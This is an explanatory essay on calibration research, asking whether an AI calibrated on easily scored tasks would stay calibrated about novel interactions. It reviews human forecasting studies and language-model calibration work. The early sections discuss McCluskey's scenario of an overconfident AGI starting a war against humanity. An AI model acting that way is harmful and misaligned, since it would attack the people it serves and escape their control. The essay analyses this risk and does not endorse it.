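# Whether AI Systems Calibrated on Easily Tested Tasks Would Be Calibrated About Novel Interactions

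## What does it mean to be calibrated about one's own abilities?

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. If it rains on about 70 of every 100 days given a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is calibrated at that figure. W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, was urging the use of numbers in weather forecasts as early as 1906, according to *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), a review of the early research by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips. A person or an AI system is calibrated about its own abilities, in the same sense, if it succeeds about as often as it predicts.

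The idea that an AI system might pass this test on some tasks and fail it badly on others comes from Peter McCluskey's *Will an Overconfident AGI Mistakenly Expect to Conquer the World?* McCluskey, who describes himself as a stock market speculator, published the short post on his blog on 25 August 2023. It also appeared on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The AGI (artificial general intelligence) he has in mind is mostly smarter than any single human.

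He writes that, among humans, being well calibrated "is not highly correlated with capabilities". He expects AGIs to be well calibrated on predictions they can easily test, but he doesn't see what would make an early AGI "well calibrated about novel interactions with humans".

McCluskey bases the weak link between calibration and capability on an observation about people, which he extends to machines. His remark about easy tests is a forecast of what training and experience will do. For novel interactions, he argues that nothing would calibrate the AI. This argument is weaker than it may look, because an uncalibrated system could err in either direction, and an AI that underrates its chances in a war stays out of the war. To conclude that the AI would overrate itself, he adds a selection argument that, among many systems, the one that most overrates itself moves first. He puts the chance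 of something like this above 10%.

The parts of the claim also depend on one another. If calibration rose steeply with capability, capability would be the mechanism that McCluskey can't find. If good habits of estimation carried over between kinds of task, a system could practise on questions with quick answers and be well prepared for questions without them. So the claim needs calibration to be both loosely connected to general ability and fairly specific to the tasks on which a system learned it.

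### The assumptions, and why war

McCluskey assumes that AI will keep improving through the same kind of innovation as in the previous decade, at roughly the same pace and at most five times faster. This rules out what he calls "foom", a sudden leap from ordinary to overwhelming ability. He also assumes that the leading systems will be at least as varied as they were in 2023, with many competitors and no single dominant AI. He therefore expects them to vary widely in how wisely they evaluate their own abilities. He assumes that AIs will not be much more risk-averse than people, though he is unsure how much developers will control this. The slow pace matters for calibration because McCluskey grants that an AGI will become better calibrated than a human if it takes enough time to mature before it does anything decisive, so he worries about an early system under pressure from rivals.

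He pictures that system as a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual access to resources. He thinks it would do better than Google or the US government at anything it can practise with reasonably clear feedback, and he gives swaying public opinion as an example. He expects war to be harder for it, because fighting one requires causal models that are hard to test, such as whether an army will retreat if it loses its supply line or a government will surrender if the capital falls. An AI without tests of its own might rely on less direct evidence, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's claims about how easily a superintelligence could build molecular machines.

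Manipulating public opinion also involves interacting with people, but it serves as the easy case because a system can send a million messages and count the replies. The easy and novel cases differ in how soon and how clearly the system learns whether its prediction was right. An AI can become calibrated about a type of conversation it has held a million times, so "novel interaction" here means only an interaction with people or other agents of a kind that the system has not attempted and had scored before.

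A reader of McCluskey's blog asked why the first AGIs would be weak at these causal models compared with their other abilities. Another reader replied that this was a plausible default, because models that are harder to test are more likely to be inaccurate, including the models in human heads. The reply is sensible, but it implies that anyone's war forecasts would be poor, including those of generals, and doesn't explain why machines would do worse.

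### The measures

Lichtenstein and colleagues define a judge as well calibrated if, in the long run, the share of true statements among all those given the same probability equals that probability. For example, someone who gives 80% to a large number of statements is well calibrated if 80% of them are true, overconfident if only 70% are, and underconfident if 95% are. To check this, researchers group forecasts into bands, such as 60% to 69%, and plot the share that came true in each band against the band's average forecast. This plot is called a calibration curve.

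Several statistics summarize the curve. Overconfidence is the average stated probability of success minus the actual success rate, when the difference is positive. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency across the bands, weighted by the size of each band. Psychologists had a measure of the same form by 1961, called "mean absolute discrepancy".

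Measured overconfidence and ECE can differ. Suppose a system forecasts a 90% chance of success on tasks at which it succeeds 70% of the time, and a 30% chance on an equal number at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Its average forecast and its success rate are both 60%, so its measured overconfidence is zero, but its ECE is 20 points. ECE, however, doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Both numbers are necessary because McCluskey's worry is about miscalibration in a particular direction.

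Discrimination, which is distinct from calibration, is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks one will succeed at than to tasks one will fail. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports both overconfidence and AUROC, because a model can overrate itself on every task and still give lower probabilities to the harder ones.

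The Brier score covers both qualities at once. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the attempt succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. The score rewards honesty: if the true chance of success is q and the forecaster states p, the expected cost works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

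which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good, despite the name. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the actual success rate, averaged over groups of identical forecasts. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall success rate. A high value means that the forecasts sort the cases into groups with clearly different success rates. Uncertainty is the overall success rate times the overall failure rate. The forecaster cannot change it because it depends only on the tasks. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) uses a two-term version, with calibration and "refinement", where refinement is uncertainty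 minus resolution.

The split shows that calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. A system that succeeds at 60% of its tasks and gives 60% to every one of them is perfectly calibrated. Its reliability term is 0, but so is its resolution, and its Brier score equals the uncertainty term, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Its AUROC is 0.5, so its forecasts are useless for choosing which tasks to attempt. Suppose another system with the same overall success rate gives 90% to one half of its tasks and 30% to the other half, and succeeds at those rates. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its resolution is 0.09, its Brier score falls to 0.15, and its AUROC is about 0.81. Its forecasts would be more useful for deciding whether to let a system try something dangerous.

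Miscalibration is easier to fix than poor resolution. Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather forecasting, point out that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. If a system has been right 65% of the time when it said 80%, its next 80% can be read as 65%. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses this correction to calculate both terms. Reliability is how much the Brier score drops when the forecasts are corrected, and resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than always stating the base rate. This is of limited help with McCluskey's question, because the correction needs a record of outcomes, and there is none for a kind of task that nobody has scored.

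### A good record with a bad patch in it

Suppose an AI system estimates that it has an 80% chance of success on each of 1,000 tasks. It succeeds at 80% of the 900 familiar tasks and 30% of the 100 novel ones.

| Tasks | Number | Stated chance | Successes | Success rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 80% | 720 | 80% | 0 points |
| Novel | 100 | 80% | 30 | 30% | 50 points |
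| All | 1,000 | 80% | 750 | 75% | 5 points |

The bottom row alone makes the system look very nearly calibrated. The pooled gap is the gap on the novel tasks times their share of the total, here 50 points times one tenth, or 5 points. If their share were one in a hundred, the pooled gap would be half a point, which no ordinary test would pick up. A test set with no novel tasks would show no gap, however wrong the system was about them. Errors can also cancel. If the system had succeeded at 770 of the familiar tasks, it would have been slightly underconfident on those, and the pooled success rate would have been exactly 80%.

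The Brier score doesn't reveal the problem either. For the system in the table, it is 0.19 whether the tasks are pooled or sorted by kind. Sorting changes only how much of the score is attributed to miscalibration. When the tasks are pooled, the miscalibration term is 0.0025, and the rest looks like the unavoidable difficulty of the tasks. When they are sorted into familiar and novel, the term is 0.025. The two results are comparable because, as Foster and Hart prove, the two-part split stays exact when forecasts are sorted more finely than by the number stated. Part of the score that had looked unavoidable therefore came from the system's failure to notice that a tenth of its tasks were unlike the others. If it had stated 30% confidence on the novel tasks, its score would have been 0.165.

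So a nearly clean overall record is roughly what we would expect if McCluskey were right, but it is equally compatible with his being wrong. Testing his claim requires a record of novel tasks alone, and someone has to decide which tasks are novel before looking at how they turned out.

### Confidence in what?

Studies of AI confidence ask for at least three different things, and results about one do not automatically hold for the others.

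The simplest kind of calibration concerns confidence in an answer. The model answers a question, such as a logic problem, and then estimates how likely it is to be right. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) tested five models on 10,000 reasoning problems and found that most of their stated confidence values exceeded 0.90, although their accuracy varied considerably. In such tests, the model has already produced its answer when it makes the estimate, and nothing it does can change which answer is correct.

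In-advance confidence is harder, because the system must judge a task it has not yet attempted, which requires knowing about its own skill as well as the task. It is also hard to measure. Barkan and colleagues asked language models for their chance of success at short Python coding tasks before the models tried them. Reasoning models can work through a problem in hidden text before they reply, so they could have solved the task first and then reported their confidence in a finished solution. To prevent this, the researchers set the allowance for hidden reasoning to zero. In-advance confidence is the kind that matters for decisions, because a system that learns only afterwards that it was likely to fail has already incurred the consequences of failing.

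A system can also have confidence in an outcome that depends on other agents, such as whether a buyer will accept an offer, an audience will be persuaded, or an enemy will give up. It can be right about its own performance and still wrong about the result. For example, it might correctly estimate a 95% chance of drafting a clear and competent offer, but put the chance that the other side then accepts at 90% when it is really 40%. It would expect to succeed about 86% of the time but would actually succeed 38% of the time.

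Success is also harder to predict when it depends on other agents, because they can adapt to the system in ways that a Python test can't. An opponent may hide its strength, bluff, learn from the first encounter, or work out what the system expects and act on that. The system's chance of success then depends partly on what the other agents believe, and past frequencies can become unreliable as soon as the system acts on them. McCluskey's novel interactions all involve agents that can respond this way, but much of the evidence that is easiest to collect comes from questions with fixed answers.

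### Why one event is not enough

Lichtenstein and colleagues observe that giving a statement a probability of .7 isn't invalidated by the statement turning out false, but that something is wrong if a person gives .7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true. Calibration is a match between a probability and a frequency, and the frequency for a single event can only be 0% or 100%. If a system gives itself a 90% chance of winning a war and loses, it may still have been perfectly calibrated, since one in ten such forecasts should fail. If it wins, it may still have been wildly overconfident. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

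A single outcome still carries some information. Suppose two systems each claim a 90% chance of success, but one's true chance is 90% and the other's is 40%. The overconfident system is six times as likely to fail, so a failure multiplies the odds that a system is the overconfident one by six, and no more. When the gap between claimed and true chances is large, a few more attempts can reveal it. A system with a true chance of 80% would win three or fewer out of ten independent attempts less than once in a thousand times, so ten scored attempts at the novel tasks in the table would probably have been enough to reveal the overconfidence. A war can't be repeated ten times to score a system's predictions, and a system that loses the first may not get a second attempt.

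A system also cannot determine whether it is calibrated by introspection. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian (a reasoner whose probabilities are consistent with each other and who updates them by Bayes' rule) expects to be well calibrated. It expects this whatever its actual record turns out to be, so its confidence in its own estimates is not evidence that they are good.

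People score forecasts of one-off events by pooling them. They take all the events to which a forecaster gave a 90% chance, such as elections, product launches and wars, and check whether nine in ten happened. This is a fair test of the forecaster's 90% forecasts in general, but the result applies to wars only if the forecaster is as well calibrated about wars as about everything else in the pool. A forecaster with 900 familiar tasks in the pool can score very well overall while being poorly calibrated about wars.

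## Are the most capable people the best calibrated?

McCluskey's remark that calibration is only weakly related to capability was about people, and psychologists have been testing that claim for almost fifty years. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published "Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?" They had volunteers answer questions and say how likely each answer was to be right. Most people were overconfident, especially those who scored lowest. Calibration was best where people got about 80% of the answers right, and on very easy questions they were underconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff still concluded that people were, in general, rather insensitive to how much they knew.

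The errors in such experiments are large. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) write that people typically get 60% of answers right when they assign them a probability of .70, and about 75% when they assign .90. When people said they were absolutely certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time, and they were willing to bet money on those answers.

The 1977 result was that people who knew more were better calibrated, at least up to a point. Much of that pattern would appear even if nobody had any insight into their own knowledge, so the result is weaker evidence against McCluskey than it first seems.

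### The hard-easy effect

People are most overconfident on the hardest tasks, less so on moderate ones, and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. This complicates comparing strong and weak performers, because a test that is hard for one person can be easy for another. Suppose two people each say they are 75% sure of their answers, and one scores 60% and the other 80%. The first is overconfident by 15 points and the second is underconfident by 5. The second looks better calibrated, even though both gave the same figure and neither showed any sign of knowing who was stronger.

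Luck produces a similar pattern. If every student in a class has a 70% chance of getting any question right and reports 70% confidence, they are all perfectly calibrated. On a test of 20 questions, chance alone will spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The bottom quarter of the class will average about 57% and look 13 points overconfident, and the top quarter will look underconfident by the same amount.

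Results by quartile are therefore hard to interpret. Improve with Metacognition's *Metacognitive Judgments of Knowing* (2015), a blog post on research with college students, reports that overconfidence fell from .46 in the lowest-scoring quarter to .10 in the highest, and from .57 to .13 among students in remedial classes. The post concludes that "the more you know, the more you know you know". That may be true, but overconfidence would also have fallen from the bottom quarter to the top if every student had predicted the same score.

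The dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect is partly about this question. Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in 1999 that unskilled people make mistakes and also fail to notice them, because noticing them takes the same skill they lack. Critics reply that a graph of overconfidence against test score would slope the same way even if unskilled people were no worse than others at noticing their mistakes.

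The size of the problem is easy to calculate. The overconfidence measure already subtracts accuracy, so anyone who correlates the two is correlating accuracy partly with its own negative. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Let *r* be the correlation between people's average confidence and their accuracy, and let *k* be the spread of confidence across people divided by the spread of accuracy. The correlation between overconfidence and accuracy is then

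(rk − 1) / √(k² + 1 − 2rk).

| Spread of confidence relative to accuracy (k) | Correlation of confidence with accuracy (r) | Correlation of overconfidence with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −.71 |
| 1 | .5 | −.50 |
| 2 | 0 | −.45 |
| 2 | .5 | 0 |

In the first row, people's confidence is unrelated to their ability, yet more capable people look much less overconfident. Confidence is moderately correlated with ability in the last row, but overconfidence is not. The correlation between ability and overconfidence, whether strong or weak, therefore doesn't establish how well capable people know their own ability.

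The pattern is still at least partly real, since someone who says 75% and scores 60% will lose money on bets at those odds. On a fixed set of tasks, more capable people are often less overconfident. The reason hardly matters to someone deciding whether to trust their forecasts on those tasks, but it does matter when the tasks change. If ability reduces overconfidence only by making a given test easier, the benefit disappears once capable people move on to tasks as hard for them as the old test was for everyone else. Capable people do tend to take on harder tasks, and fighting a war against humanity would be hard for almost any AI.

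"Overconfident" can also mean more than one thing. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, distinguish overestimating one's own performance from overrating oneself relative to others. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their performance but believe they are worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their performance but believe they are better than others.

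Researchers can avoid the artefact by measuring overconfidence on one test and ability on another, so that luck on a single test doesn't affect both measures. They can also compare people on tasks at which they succeed equally often, so that the tasks are equally hard for everyone. Or they can measure discrimination, which doesn't improve merely because a person gets more answers right.

### General intelligence

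In *The Role of Individual Differences in the Accuracy of Confidence Judgments*, Pallier, Wilkinson and colleagues (2002) gave 520 US Air Force recruits eight tests, one multiple-choice and one open-ended for each of vocabulary, general knowledge, visual puzzles and abstract reasoning. The recruits rated their confidence after every item. Pairing the tests let the researchers compare each recruit's overconfidence on one test with their accuracy on the other. They report "only a relatively small correlation between test accuracy and confidence bias".

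The paired tests correct for luck but not for differences in difficulty, since a recruit with a small vocabulary will find both vocabulary tests hard. Those differences should have pushed the correlation towards a strong negative value. The correlation was small instead, as we would expect if confidence varied a great deal between people for reasons that had little to do with ability.

Pallier and colleagues found that recruits who were confident on one kind of test tended to be confident on the others, which the researchers took as evidence of a stable confidence trait. The trait appeared again in a second experiment with 107 people, which added perceptual tests and personality questionnaires. Cognitive ability and personality seemed to play only a small part in how accurately people assessed themselves. Earlier work was consistent with these results. In one set of tests, up to 30% of participants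 erred in the opposite direction from the group average. A trait like this is close to what McCluskey's argument requires, because it means equally able agents can differ widely in how highly they rate their chances.

Other research finds modest links between intelligence and good judgment generally. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007), in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, gave people from diverse backgrounds seven decision-making tasks and found that a combined index of the results was significantly related to cognitive ability. One of the tasks compares people's confidence with their knowledge, but the result for the whole index is weak evidence about that task alone. *What intelligence tests miss*, a British Psychological Society article, draws on that study and on work by Keith Stanovich and Richard West from 1998 onwards. It reports correlations of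 roughly .20 to .35 between intelligence and performance on tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning. These tasks include spotting confirmation bias and applying Bayes' rule, so the range applies to rational thinking broadly and isn't a correlation with calibration.

Numerical skill may matter more directly. *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples* is one of the few studies of only well-educated people. In it, the more numerate participants were less overconfident, even after allowing for education, age and gender. They also deliberated more, which explained part of their advantage.

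The largest body of evidence on forecasts of real events comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its volunteers estimated the probability of events such as North Korea testing a nuclear device by a certain date. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed 743 of these volunteers over two years and 199 questions. It measured accuracy with Brier scores, adjusted for the difficulty of each question so that nobody could gain by choosing easy ones. Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative correlation in the table means that the characteristic was associated with better forecasts.

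| Characteristic of the forecaster | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Frequency of updating forecasts | −.49 |
| Working in a team | −.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | −.30 |
| Intelligence (several tests combined) | −.22 |
| Political knowledge (two tests combined) | −.22 |
| Training in probability | −.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | −.10 |

Intelligence accounted for about 5% of the differences in accuracy (the square of the .22 correlation). The true link is probably somewhat stronger. Short tests are imprecise, which weakens correlations. Correcting for this raises the correlation for the best single intelligence test, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, from .23 to about .29. The forecasters were also unusually clever. They averaged 8.56 out of 12 on the pattern puzzles, compared with 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto, and matched MIT students on a test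 of resisting tempting wrong answers. Correlations shrink when everyone in the sample is near the top of the range. This may not be a problem for McCluskey's purposes, since he is interested in differences among very capable agents.

Scores on the pattern puzzles correlated at −.22 with Brier scores on the first 50 questions to close, but at only −.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had predicted that the correlation would weaken if practice levelled out differences in ability. The change suggests that intelligence helps most when a task is new, which is some evidence against McCluskey's expectation that capability will help little with novel interactions. But these forecasters were new only to the tournament. They had followed the news for years and had a good idea of what kinds of things happen in world politics.

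All these figures concern accuracy, and a clever forecaster could earn a better Brier score through better resolution alone, while being just as overconfident as everyone else. "Weakly correlated" therefore fairly describes the link between general intelligence and the accuracy of probability forecasts, at around .2 to .3. It also fairly describes the link between intelligence and overconfidence in the one large study here that used separate tests, though that correlation depends so much on the difficulty of the test that no single number would hold elsewhere. There is too little evidence here to estimate the link between general intelligence and discrimination.

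### Knowing the subject

Perhaps the relevant kind of capability is knowledge of the subject, which can be tested with data from the same tournament. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) studied 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. For each question, they measured confidence as the probability a forecaster gave to their favoured outcome. Average confidence was 65.4%, and the favoured outcome occurred 63.3% of the time, so forecasters were overconfident by only about 2 percentage points.

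The forecasters also rated their own expertise on each question, and these ratings were not strongly related to calibration or accuracy. On average, they thought they were less expert than the other participants, yet they overestimated the chance that their forecasts were right, much as Moore and Healy's account of hard tasks would predict.

Expertise looks worse in Philip Tetlock's long-running survey of political experts, published in 2005. Moore and colleagues report that his experts were 12 points overconfident on average. They were more than 20 points overconfident about long-term outcomes in their own fields, but only about 3 points overconfident about short-term outcomes outside them. Those last two figures differ in time horizon as well as subject, and distant events are harder to predict, so expertise may not explain the whole gap. Still, people forecasting outside their fields were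 no less accurate than those who claimed expertise, so the experts' knowledge had raised their confidence without improving their forecasts.

*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* separates the measures more carefully, and covers climate science, psychological statistics and investment. It reports that experts in all three fields were less overconfident than nonexperts and more confident in their correct answers. But their resolution was about as low as that of nonexperts, and they were at least as confident in their wrong answers, so a person relying on one of them would have had little warning of the errors. The experts may have been less overconfident largely because they got more questions right.

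### Does feedback explain it better?

If ability explains so little, the obvious alternative explanation is feedback, and McCluskey's distinction between easy and novel cases depends on it. Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on errors in judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied how experienced firefighters make decisions, set out the best-known version of this idea in their 2009 work on when to trust an expert's intuition. Mellers and colleagues summarize it as saying that skill can develop only if the environment is stable enough to learn and people have opportunities to practise. A very intelligent expert with decades in the job can still lack one of these conditions.

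Weather forecasters issue probabilities every day, and by the next day they know whether it rained. Their forecasts also don't affect the weather. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed in 1977 that US forecasters were very well calibrated, and researchers have used them as the model of good calibration ever since.

Expert bridge players have similar advantages. A pair of players bids for a contract to win a certain number of tricks, then plays the hand. Each bid is in effect a bet on success, and the players learn the result within minutes. In 1987, Gideon Keren asked players how likely the contract was to succeed. The top tournament players were almost perfectly calibrated, while less expert players were overconfident.

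Physicians often do much worse. In 1981 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead asked doctors to estimate the probability of pneumonia in patients who had come in with a cough. When the doctors put the chance at nearly 90%, fewer than 20% of the patients had it. One explanation is poor feedback, since doctors in a busy clinic may never learn what happened to a patient they sent home. Another is that missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so a doctor who leans towards treatment may raise the probability estimate to match. According to Moore and colleagues, Tetlock's political experts also lacked timely and unambiguous feedback, but they had little practice, training in probability or reward for accuracy either, so feedback alone can't explain their poor calibration.

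Intelligence analysts are the exception to the feedback account, which implies that people who get little feedback should be badly overconfident. Analysts often make vague forecasts without numbers, which are hard to score, so Mellers and colleagues describe their feedback as often absent. But when David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored about 1,500 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports, in a study published in 2014, they found good calibration and good discrimination. The remaining errors were mostly underconfidence, which was greater on the harder forecasts, the reverse of the usual hard-easy effect. One plausible reason is that colleagues and managers review analysts' reports, and a confident mistake can damage a career. Even if that is not the reason, people who receive little feedback can be underconfident, and an early AI might be too.

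The two conditions are also about skill, which calibration doesn't require. Someone who always gives heads a 50% chance is well calibrated about coin tosses without being able to predict them. In an environment that can't be learned, people can be well calibrated if they notice this and keep their probabilities modest. Tetlock's experts seem to have failed to do so in their long-range forecasts.

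### Chess players and their ratings

Tournament chess seems like an ideal place to learn how skilled one is. After each rated game, a player's Elo rating goes up or down depending on the result and the opponent's strength. The ratings are public, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score.

Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, with an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. Workplace Insight's *Accurate feedback doesn't necessarily dent people's overconfidence* describes the procedure: players gave their current rating, estimated their "true" ability, and predicted their results in hypothetical ten-game matches against opponents of various strengths. On average they put their ability 89 points above their actual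 rating. By the standard Elo formula, a player with an 89-point advantage should take

1 / (1 + 10^(−89/400)) ≈ 0.62

of the available points, counting a draw as half. These players were therefore claiming about 62% against opponents who, on their record, should have held them to 50%. That is about as large as the overconfidence of Tetlock's political experts, who had far worse feedback.

When the researchers checked a year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they had claimed. This is evidence against the defence that their ratings simply lagged behind their ability, as can happen when players are improving. It also makes bad luck an unlikely explanation, because ratings lowered by a run of bad results should have recovered. However, the questions about matches were hypothetical, and players with nothing at stake may treat "true ability" as their ability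 on a good day.

Low-rated chess players overestimated themselves most, and the top-rated players were calibrated. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* calls this perhaps the strongest evidence yet for the Dunning-Kruger effect. The evidence for the pattern is strong because a rating built up over many games depends much less on luck than a single quiz score does. But it gives weaker support to Kruger and Dunning's explanation, since weak players can see their weakness in their ratings without needing chess skill. Something else must sustain their overconfidence, such as hope, pride or a habit of blaming losses on bad days. Dunning told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, that overconfidence is inevitable but that people can manage it.

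General intelligence correlates only weakly with good forecasting, but the very best chess and bridge players were well calibrated about their own games. Their skill may have made them better judges of themselves, or judging themselves honestly may have helped them become skilled. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect them to be well calibrated about a game they have never played.

Two studies of bridge players suggest that the effect of feedback can be narrow. *Unskilled and optimistic* followed competitive players who predicted their results before each session and learned the outcome afterwards. It reports that they knew how their skill compared with their opponents' but still predicted better results than they achieved, especially the weaker players. The experts in Keren's study were almost perfectly calibrated about whether a contract would be made. The contrast is only suggestive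 because the two groups differed in skill, but they also answered different questions. Players have to estimate the chance of making a contract in order to bid well, and they lose points when the estimate is wrong, but the game has no penalty for predicting too good a result for the session.

Feedback about results may be less useful for calibration than feedback about people's stated probabilities, combined with some penalty for getting them wrong. Chess players constantly see their results, but the rating system never scores their beliefs about their own strength. Weather forecasters and the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, by contrast, had their probabilities scored directly.

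### What an hour of training did

Even in the forecasting tournament, feedback doesn't neatly explain the results. If the forecasters had learned calibration from their scores, it should have improved with experience, but Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between people with one, two and three years in the tournament. In the first month, confidence averaged 59.0% and accuracy 57.0%, so calibration was already good before the forecasters had received much feedback. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* also finds little support for the popular belief that older people are less overconfident than the young.

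One hour of online training, however, had a lasting effect. It taught forecasters to ask how often similar events had happened before, warned them about overconfidence, and included a short quiz with feedback. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive the training or not, and to work alone or in teams of about 15.

| Group | Average confidence | Success rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
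| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training worked mainly by lowering confidence, and teamwork mainly by raising accuracy. The training result fits a suspicion raised decades earlier. *Categorical Confidence* (Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, 1983) noted that the few procedures known to reduce overconfidence were directive, and may have suggested to people how to change their answers without giving them a better sense of how much they knew.

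Overconfidence also varied widely between people. In the untrained solo group, its standard deviation was 9.4 points, more than twice the group's average, though some of that spread is luck. Forecasters were poorly calibrated when they were most confident. They expressed absolute certainty in 7.8% of their forecasts, and these came true only 84% of the time, less often than forecasts made with 95% confidence. The extreme forecasts did particularly badly when people made them early in the life of a question, with little information.

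The tournament can't show how much of the forecasters' good calibration came from feedback, because all of them received it. They also all had to give a probability to every possible outcome, knew someone would score their answers, and had volunteered for a forecasting contest. Any of these might explain why even the untrained people working alone showed much less overconfidence than the 9 points typical of earlier studies.

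More intensive practice has had narrower benefits. In 1980 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 45 minutes of instruction in calibration, followed by 22 hour-long test sessions. A later experiment by other researchers used six two-hour sessions. Moore and colleagues note that overconfidence fell in both cases, but the improvement faded with time and carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent.

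## How well calibrated are AI systems on questions that are easy to check?

Weather forecasters and the tournament volunteers were well calibrated, and both had their probabilities scored. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are also scored on their probabilities in the first stage of training.

### How predicting words rewards calibration

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, a stage called pre-training. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training then penalizes the model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty, called cross-entropy loss, is about 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%.

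Like the Brier score, cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and in cases like this one the first is right 60% of the time. A model that gives the first answer probability p has an expected loss of

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 0.6. If the model gives 70%, it pays 0.696 on average instead of 0.673, so training pushes the 70% down.

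In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalize this argument. They consider multiplying the probability of every text the model rates above some threshold by a common factor, then rescaling all probabilities so that they add up to 1. They show that the loss changes with this factor at a rate equal to the gap between how often the model would produce such text and how often it occurs in the training data. As long as there is a gap, this kind of rescaling would reduce the loss, so a model flexible enough to learn it should finish training with a small gap. The argument covers only one threshold at a time, so it is weaker than a guarantee of low ECE.

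A model can word the same answer to an open question in many ways, so no single token's probability measures its confidence in that answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. Their theory predicts good calibration if the model has had only next-word training, the questions resemble its training data, and the model can estimate before it starts writing how likely it is to arrive at each answer. The theory isn't fully proved, because it assumes that pre-training makes every easily learned improvement.

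The results fit it well, though. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions. When pre-trained models answered directly, nearly all were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). When the same models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but so many of the 50 attempts at each problem gave other answers that its share of the attempts understated its reliability.

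### Token probabilities and stated percentages

A chatbot asked how sure it is might write "80%". The model produces this stated confidence in the same way as any other text. Pre-training rewards the model for predicting how often "80%" comes next in a document, which depends on what people tend to write there. Pre-training doesn't compare the figure with the model's own success rate, so the argument from cross-entropy loss doesn't extend to stated percentages.

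Stated confidence also tends to come in round numbers, while token probabilities don't. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that ordinary chat models stated a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their replies to one set of questions, as people tend to do, while fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5%. For the three models that allowed a comparison, the two measures had similar ECE, with stated confidence slightly ahead. The comparison somewhat disadvantages token probabilities, because the models reasoned in writing before they answered. Once a model has written that the answer must be C, the token "C" is almost certain to come next, whether or not C is right.

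Companies often don't give outsiders access to token probabilities, so many recent studies rely on stated confidence. Earlier results based on token probabilities don't necessarily apply to stated confidence.

### What Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an influential early study from the AI company Anthropic, tested four pre-trained models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. The researchers used multiple-choice collections such as MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, and BIG Bench, a large and varied set of tasks. They showed each model the questions with lettered options and recorded the probability it gave to each letter.

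The largest model was well calibrated, even on questions that were hard for it. Calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt included a few worked examples. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model was biased against choosing that option.

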